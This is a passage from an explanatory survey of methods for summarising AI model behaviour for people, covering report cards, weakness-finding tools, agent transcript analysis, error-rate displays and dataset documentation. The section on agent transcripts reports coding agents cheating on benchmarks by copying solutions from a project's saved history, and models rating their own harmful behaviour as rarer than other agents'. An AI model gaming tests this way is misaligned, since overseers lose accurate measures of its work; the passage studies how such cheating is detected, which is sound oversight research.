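| High-school mathematics | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| High-school physics | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| College mathematics | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| High-school chemistry | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Machine learning | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| High-school world history | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| High-school biology | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
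| AI risk: preferring immediate rewards | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| AI risk: accepting harmful changes to itself | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Chinese grammar | 0.78 | – | 0.82 |

In high-school mathematics, the guesser scored 0.75 with the cards, while a simple rule based on knowing which model was stronger scored 0.72. Across the seven academic subjects, the cards' average advantage over that rule was less than two percentage points. The rule had an answer key, whereas the guesser had to work out which answers were right. Even so, most of what the guesser got from a card could have been a general impression that one model was better than the other. Yang and colleagues also found that the guesser did better when the two models were further apart in ability.

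The reported standard errors are below 0.01, but all 8,640 trials in a subject reuse the same nine models and a limited set of questions. A different group of models could easily change a three-point advantage.

On the two AI-risk tests, raw examples beat the cards by 15 or 16 points. One of these tests has questions about whether a model would consent to changes that make it less helpful, harmless or honest. Models often answer such questions with stock phrases like "As an AI language model". A few examples are enough to reveal these phrases, but the cards are meant to leave out style.

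Yang and colleagues therefore removed the stylistic clues and ran the test again. For the academic subjects, another language model paraphrased the answers. For the AI-risk questions, paraphrasing did not hide each model's style well enough, so the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the chosen option, such as "(A)". Accuracy fell much further with raw examples than with cards, and the cards now gave the best results.

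This supports the claim that the cards describe what models do rather than how they write. But deleting the reasoning removes information about why a model gave its answer, as well as its style. Two models may refuse the same request, one because it identified the harm and the other because it misread the question, and they look identical if only the answer "(B)" is kept.

Language models did all the matching, and the result depends heavily on which model guesses. In a smaller experiment with five models and four subjects, Llama 3.1 405B scored between 0.70 and 0.84 with the cards. The much weaker Llama 3 8B scored between 0.43 and 0.49, no better than chance. A high score therefore shows that a capable language model can use the cards, but doesn't show whether a manager could.

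### Rankings and human ratings

A card can identify a model without being accurate about its ability, for instance by mentioning a verbal habit. Yang and colleagues therefore used a separate test of faithfulness, which compares two rankings of the same models. Both use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players gain points for winning and lose them for losing. All models start at 1,200, and each comparison changes a model's rating as follows:

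New rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result depends on the gap between the two ratings:

Expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A model rated 1,400 has an expected result of about 0.76 against one rated 1,200. It gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it does not.

For the first ranking, a model won a comparison on an academic question if it answered correctly and its opponent did not. For the second, a language model read the two models' cards and picked the better model without seeing any answers. The researchers then calculated R², which measures how well one set of ratings predicts the other, where 1 is a perfect fit. Ratings from the cards fitted the real results better than either ratings from a few raw examples or the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena,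 a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

This is a narrow test of faithfulness. A card could put a model in the right place in the ranking by saying only "excellent at mathematics", or by getting the overall level right and every detail wrong. Checking whether a model struggles with combinatorics requires giving it combinatorics questions and counting its mistakes. Yang and colleagues give an example where the card was right. Asked how many ways there are to choose three playing cards of different suits from a pack, Llama 3 8B answered 1,716 instead of 8,788. But a single example cannot show how often the cards' details are correct.

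People first took part in the last stage, when eighteen volunteers who knew the subjects gave 230 sets of ratings for relevance, informativeness and clarity. The averages were above 4 out of 5. The volunteers saw a question, the model's answer, and an extract from the card rather than the whole card. A language model had picked the extract for its relevance to the question. There was no control group to rate extracts from another model's card, which would have served the same purpose as the placebo explanations in the previous section. Without one, the scores cannot show whether the volunteers valued a true description or would have liked any plausible one.

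Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the volunteers with a language model given the same instructions. Its ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.3 for relevance and informativeness, and at 0.04 for clarity. Language models may be adequate for matching cards to answers, but on this evidence their ratings are a poor guide to what people find clear.

### Asking a model to describe itself

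Asking a model for its own summary would take less work. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether such accounts are specific to the model that gives them. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, on topics such as lying under pressure and discrimination. In one set, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected. They then compared several ways of predicting these rates.

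| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

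The models' predictions evidently reflected some information about how AI systems behave, but very little about how the models differed from one another. Llama 3.3 70B, when asked how often it would abandon a correct answer, predicted 0% for every subject. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Given the same record of a model's past behaviour, an outside model predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19). This supports the approach in Report Cards, where a separate model writes the summary from evidence.

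The results may also help explain why the cards added so little in school subjects. When Blandfort and Pawar measured ability in different academic subjects, the models mostly did worst in the same ones. Only about 4% of the variation that the tests could reliably measure was specific to one model. In tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, the share was as high as 97%. A summary can be specific to one model only where models differ, and elsewhere a general description is accurate.

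### Finding weaknesses and side effects

More recent systems attach better evidence to each statement. EvalTree, the method that Zeng and colleagues tested with planted weaknesses, starts with a model's score on each question in a benchmark. A language model labels each question with the skill it requires, and EvalTree groups similar skills into broader ones to form a tree. It then looks for branches where the model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen level, and the names of those branches become the summary. For example, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyse shapes.

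Each weakness therefore comes with a set of questions and a score that readers can inspect. EvalTree runs many significance tests without correcting for their number, so some weaknesses in a list may be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues checked the lists on questions that EvalTree had not used. The model did worse on the skills EvalTree named than on those named by two rival methods. EvalTree also recovered the planted weaknesses better than its rivals for most list lengths.

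Zeng and colleagues then had a language model write practice questions aimed at the weaknesses listed in the summaries, and trained a model on them. The model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose 2.5 times as much as it did with general mathematics questions. This shows that the lists contained useful information, though another program used it.

Developers who alter a model also need to know what else changed. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compare a model before and after a change. They criticise Report Cards and similar work for lacking rigorous statistical checks. In their method, a language model typically reads 20 pairs of answers to related prompts and writes a statement of how the two versions differ. A second language model then reads new, unlabelled answers one at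 a time and uses the statement to judge which version wrote each. The researchers keep a statement only if these judgements pass a significance test that corrects for the large number of statements tested.

To test the method, researchers instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personalities and looked for the change in its answers to prompts about other traits. In all 144 runs, at least one statement correctly described the assigned personality, but on average only 65% of the groups of prompts produced such a statement. Most of the rest produced statements that passed the statistical test but described a related, vaguer trait.

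In one real case, researchers had edited ten facts in a model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional yes-or-no test showed almost no change in the model's expressed attitudes. The new method showed that the edited model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about an entertainer. In another case, developers had trained a model to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 statements based on prompts about personality passed the test, but about ten of the 50 based on prompts to complete factual sentences did.

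Pope and colleagues warn that a statement can pass the test even if parts of it are wrong, because one correct detail may be enough to tell the versions apart. Checking each claim separately would help. Their method then condenses the statements that passed into a short list of themes but does not test the themes, which are probably all a busy manager would read.

### Summaries of what agents did

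An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A transcript is the record of those steps. It can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts* by Transluce, an AI research organisation. Transluce built a tool called Docent to search and summarise transcripts.

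Transluce's *Docent Agent* promises a report that cites every run behind each claim, so a reader can check the transcripts. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, a fundraising appeal, lists more than 25 organisations that use Docent, including AI companies and safety evaluators, and reports that the tool played a part in safety analysis before the release of Claude 4. Specialists are well placed to notice errors, but their use of the tool is not evidence that its summaries are accurate.

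One investigation with Docent examined two OpenAI coding models, GPT-5.1 Codex and its predecessor. The newer model scored 6.5 percentage points lower on a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* attributes the gap to time-outs rather than performance, since the newer model ran out of time in 49% of cases and the older one in 29%. Slowness is still poor performance if the work has deadlines. "Scored lower" and "ran out of time more often" are both true, but a manager might read them quite differently.

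Citations make false claims easier to catch, but they do not show which runs the report should have mentioned and did not. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, evaluators at the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and other organisations, address this in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). They advise having people label a sample of transcripts, ideally without seeing the verdicts of the program that analyses them, and then comparing the labels with the verdicts. The sample should include transcripts in which the program found nothing, because otherwise nobody will discover what it missed. They also recommend making the program quote the relevant passage, since language models sometimes report content that is clearly not there. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI used such tools to find and fix cases of models cheating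 in its tests.

An accurate description can still leave out what matters. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) compares automatic error reports with people's notes on the same failures. In one case, a person noted that the answer stopped early because it reached a length limit, while the automatic report described it as incomplete. Both were correct, but a developer could learn what to fix only from the person's note.

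*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives a more serious example. Some coding agents had cheated by looking through a project's saved history and copying the correct solution. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 such a step, the model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report about this kind of cheating.

The tool Hodoscope leaves that judgement to people. A language model summarises every action in general terms, leaving out details of the particular project. The program places similar actions close together on a map and highlights those that are much more common in one group of transcripts than in others. A person then reads a few of the highlighted actions.

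With this tool, the researchers found that agents could get the solutions to the Commit0 benchmark in the same way. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and the model took almost four times as long. This is unusually good evidence that the description was true, because the description predicted what would happen when someone changed the test. Four other models each dropped about 12.5 points. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the test had only 16 tasks, so each of those four models probably solved two fewer tasks. A change that small could be partly due to chance.

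Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the written summaries helped. On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, a reviewer following Hodoscope's order would reach the first clear case of cheating after about three actions. Without the summaries it would take about 31, roughly the same as reading actions at random. On the other two benchmarks, leaving out the summaries made a smaller difference. A program calculated these figures by checking where known cases of cheating came in the list. In the case studies, the tool's own developers read the highlighted actions and needed less than ten minutes for each discovery.

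## Telling people how often and where a model fails

Readers can misinterpret an accurate error rate, most easily when the model is meant to detect something rare, such as fraud.

### One set of results in three forms

Suppose the benefits agency tests a second fraud classifier on 10,000 new claims, 1% of them fraudulent. The supplier might report the results as percentages: "The model flags 90% of fraudulent claims for investigation and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It is about 95% accurate." An official who reads this may well assume that a flagged claim is very probably fraudulent.

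The same results look different as counts, which show that only about 15% of the flagged claims were fraudulent: "Of 10,000 claims, 100 were fraudulent. The model flagged 90 of these and missed 10. It also flagged 495 of the 9,900 honest claims. Of the 585 claims it flagged, 90 were fraudulent."

The third form is a table of right and wrong answers, which specialists call a confusion matrix.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
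|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (right) | 495 (wrong) | 585 |
| Passed | 10 (wrong) | 9,405 (right) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Specialists call the 90 claims "true positives", the 495 "false positives", the 10 "false negatives" and the 9,405 "true negatives". "Positive" means only that the model flagged the claim.

Most of the model's accuracy comes from the 9,405 honest claims it did not flag. A model that flagged nothing would be right about all 9,900 honest claims, so it would be 99% accurate without catching any fraud. The 495 wrongly flagged claims in the table are 5% of the honest claims but 85% of the flagged ones, so the percentages are easy to misread.

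The share of flags that are right depends on how common fraud is, which specialists call the base rate:

Share of flags that are right = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

If the model still flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, the results for other base rates are as follows.

| Fraudulent claims in 10,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
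|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A supplier that tested a fraud-detection model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims could truthfully report that 95% of the claims it flagged were fraudulent. If an agency where fraud is rare used the same model, most of the flagged claims would be honest.

The developer can also set the model to flag only the most suspicious claims. It might then catch 60 of the 100 fraudulent claims and wrongly flag 99 honest ones. A larger share of its flags would be right (38%), but it would miss 40 fraudulent claims. *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (2019) describes an interface that lets people without technical training explore such trade-offs. One version uses confusion matrices and another uses text.

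### Which form lay readers understand

Using counts instead of percentages is a known remedy for base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how rare something is. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) illustrates this with a standard puzzle. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If the test never misses the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having it. In the count version, 50 of every 1,000 healthy people test positive, so it is easier to see that false alarms far outnumber real cases. However, the puzzle is about a disease, and people who get the sum right could still make a poor decision about a classifier.

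The evidence on how to lay out the table is better. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, used real results from COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants in the United States are to reoffend. They first showed a standard confusion matrix to seven interviewees and 102 survey respondents. Almost everyone struggled with terms such as "false positive". About half the survey respondents were unsure which way to read the table, and nearly as many confused "positive" with "true positive".

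The researchers then randomly assigned 483 people to one of five displays. One was the standard matrix, and another was the same table with plain labels, such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended". The other three used plain labels in a tree diagram, a bar chart and a flow chart. Participants answered 11 questions with the display in front of them.

| Display | Correct answers out of 11 | Perceived ease of understanding (1 to 7) |
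|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Matrix with plain labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Tree diagram | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Bar chart | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Flow chart | 8.9 | 4.8 |

Plain labels improved both scores significantly. The flow chart added another 0.73 correct answers, but people did not rate it easier to understand, perhaps because it was unfamiliar, so a designer who relied on ratings would have had no reason to prefer it. The flow chart's benefit is less certain than that of plain labels, and the flow chart did not differ significantly from the bar chart.

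Plain labels mainly helped people find the right number and predict how the program would treat a new defendant. They made no significant difference on a set of four questions that involved comparing groups or working out percentages, though the flow chart did improve scores on this set. Two of the four questions tested whether people could distinguish the share of people who did not reoffend that the program labelled high risk from the share of people labelled high risk who did not reoffend. The 5% and 85% in the fraud example differ in the same way. All five displays were tables or charts, so the experiment cannot show whether a sentence with counts works better than one with percentages.

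*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) later combined Shen and colleagues' flow chart and bar chart, and reported that adding totals was very helpful for comparing two models. In *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors* (2019), Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman designed a simplified chart of errors for people who use a classifier's results.

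People can disagree about what counts as an error, however a summary is laid out. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), public defenders discuss AI evidence in US courts. One gave the example of a face recognition program that returns ten possible matches, including the right person, which could count as a success or as nine false positives. Another thought the error rate for a forensic method should have taken inconclusive results into account. The same problem arises with the fraud classifier if investigators cannot establish whether some flagged claims were honest. The lawyers also worried that judges and jurors would ignore an error rate as small as 0.001%, although this was their impression and was not tested on jurors.

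### Describing where a model fails

A behaviour description states how a model performs on a particular kind of case, such as "The model wrongly flags one in three honest claims from seasonal workers." Unlike an overall error rate, it helps an official see which flags to doubt. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) gives examples such as a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time, and a captioning program that often describes mountain climbing as skiing. The paper recommends short descriptions that readers can act on, covering only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

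Retraining a model to fix a known fault can require examples that are expensive or hard to find, and it may introduce new faults elsewhere. Developers can publish a description of the fault while they work on a fix.

To test whether such descriptions help, Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person did one of three tasks: telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, sorting satellite images into ten types, or identifying ten species of bird. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the same answers with behaviour descriptions. The researchers excluded 16 people, mostly for failing an attention check, which left about 23 in each of the nine groups.

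The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. They told participants that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases each person saw.

| Cases | Correct AI answers | Behaviour description in the third group? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary cases | 19 | No |
| 5 from the first difficult kind (for example, reviews of under 50 words) | 2 | Yes |
| 5 from the second difficult kind (for example, reviews with more than three exclamation marks) | 1 | Yes |

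A description appeared next to each difficult case. For reviews, it gave the AI's accuracy on that kind of review. For images and birds, it stated how often the AI confused two categories, such as red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers.

People who had the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone on reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22 percentage points) and birds (0 to 16 points). Accuracy did not differ significantly on satellite images, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without help.

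These results do not isolate the effect of the descriptions, because the third group also had the AI. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group with the AI alone in any task, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

On reviews, people given descriptions did better than people working alone because they did better on ordinary cases, where the AI was nearly always right. They did no better than anyone else on the difficult reviews. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that warnings about some cases made people more willing to follow the AI on the others. This is plausible, but on ordinary cases the paper reports significant differences only from the group without AI.

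Descriptions helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without descriptions did worse on these birds than people working alone, evidently because they accepted its mistakes, and adding descriptions removed that harm. But people who saw descriptions did not rate the AI as significantly more or less helpful or trustworthy than people who did not.

### Knowing that the model is wrong is not knowing the answer

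A reader who rejects a model's answer still needs a better one. When there are only two possible answers, choosing the other may be enough. On the ten difficult hotel reviews, always reversing the AI's answer would have given seven correct answers, compared with three for always following it. Participants did not reliably reverse the AI's answers, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest that they did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

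With ten species of bird to choose from, rejecting the AI's answer still leaves nine. The woodpecker description was useful because it named the two species that the AI confused, so the participant could look at the picture again. An official who learns that most flags on seasonal workers are wrong has nothing similar to check. Approving every flagged claim from these workers would reduce mistakes but let through all the fraudulent ones. To do better, the official needs other evidence, such as a letter from the employer.

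Rejecting an unreliable model can make things worse. If the model is right in 40% of cases of a certain kind and the reader alone would be right in 30%, the reader does better to follow the model. A useful description therefore has to account for the reader's ability as well as the model's.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, a program that compares people's answers with an AI model's and looks for groups of similar cases where people should change how much they rely on the model. A language model describes each group in words. The program then looks for cases that fit the description but lie outside the group, or that lie inside the group but don't fit the description, and has the language model revise the text. For example, the language model described a set of apple pictures as "fruit" when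 it had no outside cases for contrast, but as "apple" when it did.

The researchers taught the resulting descriptions to people who had to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs with an AI's help. Accuracy was 82.6% with this training and 77.2% without it, with about 50 people in each condition. Everyone first saw a card showing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image, such as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none. The gain was therefore in addition to any benefit from the card. In a second experiment, with exam questions and GPT-3.5, accuracy was 74.4% with training and 75.0% without.

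People in the second experiment may not have learned when the model was unreliable, or they may have learned this and still not known the answers. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people the same descriptions and asked only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lesson, 18 were better at anticipating its failures. The study had no control group and used the same questions before and after, so practice may account for part of the improvement. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Still, the result shows how a study that scores only final answers could miss what people learned.

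After the lesson, the share of correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% on questions about general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. The drop apparently happened because people applied descriptions to questions that did not match them.

Stringham and colleagues also propose two measures for deciding which weaknesses are worth teaching:

- **Coverage** = the model's errors on this kind of case / all its errors
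- **Error ratio** = its errors on this kind of case / its correct answers on this kind of case

The second fraud classifier made 505 errors. If 200 of them were on claims from seasonal workers, and it was right about another 300 such claims, the description "claims from seasonal workers" would have a coverage of 40% (200 of the 505 errors) and an error ratio of 0.67 (200 errors to 300 correct results). A description such as "difficult claims" might have high coverage but a low error ratio, because the model gets many difficult claims right. "Claims from retired beekeepers" might have a high error ratio but low coverage, because few claims come from retired beekeepers.

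Stringham and colleagues looked for kinds of school mathematics problem that a model gets wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which accounted for 11%. As models improve, there may be fewer weaknesses to teach people about, and these may account for only a small part of the remaining errors.

### Showing examples

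A developer can also show readers a few of the model's successes and failures and let them form their own impression, which will depend heavily on the examples chosen. A random sample of six claims would probably contain no fraud. Six dramatic failures would show more about the model's weaknesses but make it look worse than it is.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports an experiment in which 184 people saw a classifier's results with different proportions of errors. People who saw 4% errors trusted the system more, and rated it as more correct overall, than people who saw 12% or 28%. But people who saw more errors tended to rate the individual errors as more correct. Anyone who shows readers examples chosen for their interest should therefore also tell them how common such cases are.

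Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, describe a method for choosing examples from models that predict how something changes over time, such as a patient's heart rate. It works as follows:

1. The user decides what makes a stretch of data important, for example a steady rise, a sudden change or a value outside the normal range.
2. The program scores every stretch on each of these measures and chooses a top-scoring one as the first example.
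3. It takes several high-scoring candidates and adds the one least like the examples already chosen. The comparison allows for differences in timing, so two similar surges count as alike even if one comes slightly later.
4. It repeats the third step, moving between the measures, until it has enough examples. The user can also ask for some of average importance.

To test whether such summaries help people understand a model, the researchers showed 103 people, mainly science and engineering students, six examples of a model predicting share prices. The model repeated the previous price with some random variation. Participants then saw four new price charts, each with three possible predictions, and had to pick the one made by the same model, which is a test of simulatability. Guessing would give a score of 0.33.

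The 49 people who saw examples chosen by INSIGHTS scored 0.77 on average. The other 54 saw examples chosen by ProtoDash, an existing method that selects typical cases, and averaged 0.68. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.08). Both groups did much better than chance, but every participant saw examples, so the study cannot show how much the summaries helped. It also used only one very simple model.

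The INSIGHTS group rated its examples as more complete and the task as less demanding. In separate interviews, three intensive care doctors looked at summaries of a model that predicts heart rates. They noticed more about the model's behaviour with INSIGHTS than with ProtoDash or randomly chosen examples. One correctly suspected that the model gave extra weight to the last three readings. But they called the model "good" and trustworthy whichever summary they saw.

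### What people infer from a few answers

Most users guess what a language model can do from the few questions they have tried, not from a careful selection of examples. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses by asking people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showing them its answer to a different question, and asking again. They collected 18,972 such judgements using questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles.

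For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. A correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, should have little effect on what people expect in arithmetic. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that were more likely to produce a change, and trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimate. It predicted that they would do so in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

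A more capable model can make more mistakes in use, because people infer what it can do from what they have seen it do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. Users of the first soon learn to give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. Users of the second see it solve advanced problems and trust it with basic calculus too, which it gets wrong.

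To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight language models. If *b* is the estimated probability a person gives to a correct answer, the score for each question before scaling is:

- *b* if the model answers correctly
- α × (1 − *b*) if it answers wrongly

A larger α puts more weight on questions the model gets wrong. An α of 1 suits a person who will use the model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, while an α of 99 suits someone who requires 99%, as a person seeking medical advice might.

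GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% level (0.569) and the worst at the 99% level (0.379). The paper concludes that people can become overconfident in more capable models, and that this matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence that GPT-4 drops from best to worst is weak, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 at the 99% level, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores also used beliefs estimated by the small language model, not decisions that people actually made. These estimates do suggest that, for each of the eight models, people would on average put the chance of a correct answer at about 60% on questions the model got wrong.

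Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge AI as they would judge a person, taking failure at an easy task as a sign of low ability and success at a hard one as a sign of high ability. They tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and it found the problems that were hard for people no harder than the rest. Participants still expected it to do worse on those problems, but the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers.

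In a further experiment, 117 people chose between a human and an AI to solve each of 60 problems, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right on 66% of both easy and hard problems, while the humans were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. But 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

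The same habit can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents useless answers from a chatbot that gives mostly good parenting advice. Some answers were understandable mistakes, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others were equally useless but stranger, such as an answer about baby food. After the understandable mistakes, 49% of participants asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% after the strange ones.

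In some areas, however, what people find hard is a reasonable guide to what a model will find hard. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and language models on everyday reasoning, including questions about where objects are relative to one another. People averaged 71%, and the questions they found harder also tended to be harder for the models, even after the researchers allowed for how common the wording was. Someone who judges a model by human standards may therefore predict its mistakes fairly well in everyday reasoning but badly in school mathematics.

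## Summaries of datasets

Many of a model's mistakes come from its training data, so a good description of the data can help readers anticipate failures that have not yet shown up in tests. The agency considering the fraud classifier would want to know where the old claims came from and how investigators chose which to examine. If investigators relied on tips from neighbours, the dataset mostly contains the kinds of fraud that neighbours notice.

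The agency also needs to know who is in the data and who is missing. Gaps are easy to overlook because nothing in the file marks them. People who gave up halfway through the application form are not recorded, and some claims may be labeled "honest" only because nobody investigated them.

Even a complete and accurate dataset can be unsuitable for the task. If benefit law has changed since the supplier collected the claims, or if the claims came from a city and the agency serves a farming region, the agency will be using the model on cases unlike those it was trained on.

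### What people write when they describe data

In *Everything you always wanted to know about a dataset*, Koesten, Simperl and colleagues (2018) studied what people look for in a dataset and what they mention when they describe one. In the first study, 69 students, most of them data science master's students, kept diaries while they searched for data for a course project. They most often mentioned the file format (44% of responses), followed by the data's scope, such as the places and years it covers (36%), its origin (28%) and its level of detail (19%).

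In the second study, 30 people who worked with data or had some training in it each described five unfamiliar datasets in up to 100 words. The topics included earthquakes, police killings and swine flu. Another 50 people, who did small paid jobs through a website, wrote descriptions of 50 to 100 words. Everyone had to write for readers who could not see the data. The table covers the five datasets that both groups described.

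| Content of the description | People with data experience | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| The topic in one phrase | 89% | 86% |
| Places covered | 73% | 71% |
| File format or structure | 61% | 52% |
| Basic statistics, such as the number of rows | 56% | 74% |
| Quality, such as missing values | 55% | 23% |
| Origin | 45% | 24% |
| Possible uses | 15% | 5% |

The crowd workers gave more statistics, possibly because they had seen sample descriptions that contained them. The experienced group wrote about the data's quality and origin roughly twice as often, but mentioned its origin in fewer than half of their descriptions.

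How often writers mentioned a dataset's origin depended on the file. The swine flu data had a column of links to its sources, and 90% of the experienced group's descriptions mentioned its origin, compared with 10% for the data on police killings. The writers evidently described what they could see in the file, and they could not see from it who was missing from the data.

Koesten and colleagues used these results to design a template for people who publish data. They did not test whether readers found the descriptions useful, and they call such a test a necessary next step. However, they cite earlier studies in which doctors and nurses made better decisions after reading a written summary of patient data than after looking at graphs.

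### Questionnaires for the people who make datasets

The creators of a dataset know things about it that nobody else can learn from the file. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a questionnaire to record this knowledge, because machine learning had no standard way of documenting data. The creators publish their answers, called a datasheet, with the data. Developers can then compare the datasheet with their intended use.

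The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists the seven areas that the questions cover. The questions in this table are examples for the fraud data.

| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the supplier put the claims together? |
| Composition | How many come from seasonal workers, and which groups are missing? |
| Collection | Which offices provided the claims, and over what period? |
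| Cleaning and labelling | Who decided that a claim was fraudulent, and on what evidence? |
| Uses | For which decisions is the data unsuitable? |
| Distribution | Who may have a copy? |
| Maintenance | Who corrects a label after a successful appeal? |

A supplier writing free text can leave out seasonal workers without anyone noticing, but a blank answer to a direct question about them stands out. The questionnaire therefore gives checkers the independent list of contents they need to find omissions. A supplier can still give a vague answer, such as "claims from a range of occupations", and readers without access to the data cannot check the answers.

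Several similar proposals followed, including data cards, which are structured summaries of the main facts about a dataset. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) mentions specialised versions for art and health data and adds one for speech recordings.

In the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), Karen Boyd noted that nobody yet knew whether such documents would help engineers find and address ethical problems in their work. Boyd's 2021 paper, which *Right the docs* (2023) cites in its study of how people document voice datasets, concludes that datasheets help engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data. But an engineer who notices that the data contains hardly any seasonal workers may still lack the time or authority to collect more claims.

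### Typical and unusual examples

Some readers will learn more from a few actual records than from a description. Random picks tend to miss small groups, but a program can choose more carefully:

1. It calculates how similar the records are to one another, for instance by comparing income, household and work history.
2. It picks a few typical records that together resemble the whole dataset as closely as possible.
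3. It looks for records that the typical ones represent badly, and picks several that also differ from each other.
4. It shows readers both sets, labelled "typical" and "unusual".

For benefit claims, the typical records might include an office worker who has lost a job and a single parent on part-time wages. The unusual records might include a fruit picker with seven employers in one year, as a warning that not everyone in the data resembles the office worker. They might also include a claimant whose age was mistyped as 140. The program can't distinguish a rare kind of person from a mistake, so readers have to do it themselves. They also need to know how common the unusual records are, as they do with examples of a model's errors.

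The choice depends on how the program measures similarity. If it ignores the number of employers, the fruit picker may not stand out. The test of INSIGHTS described earlier provides only indirect evidence on whether such examples help, because its participants saw a model's predictions rather than records from a dataset.

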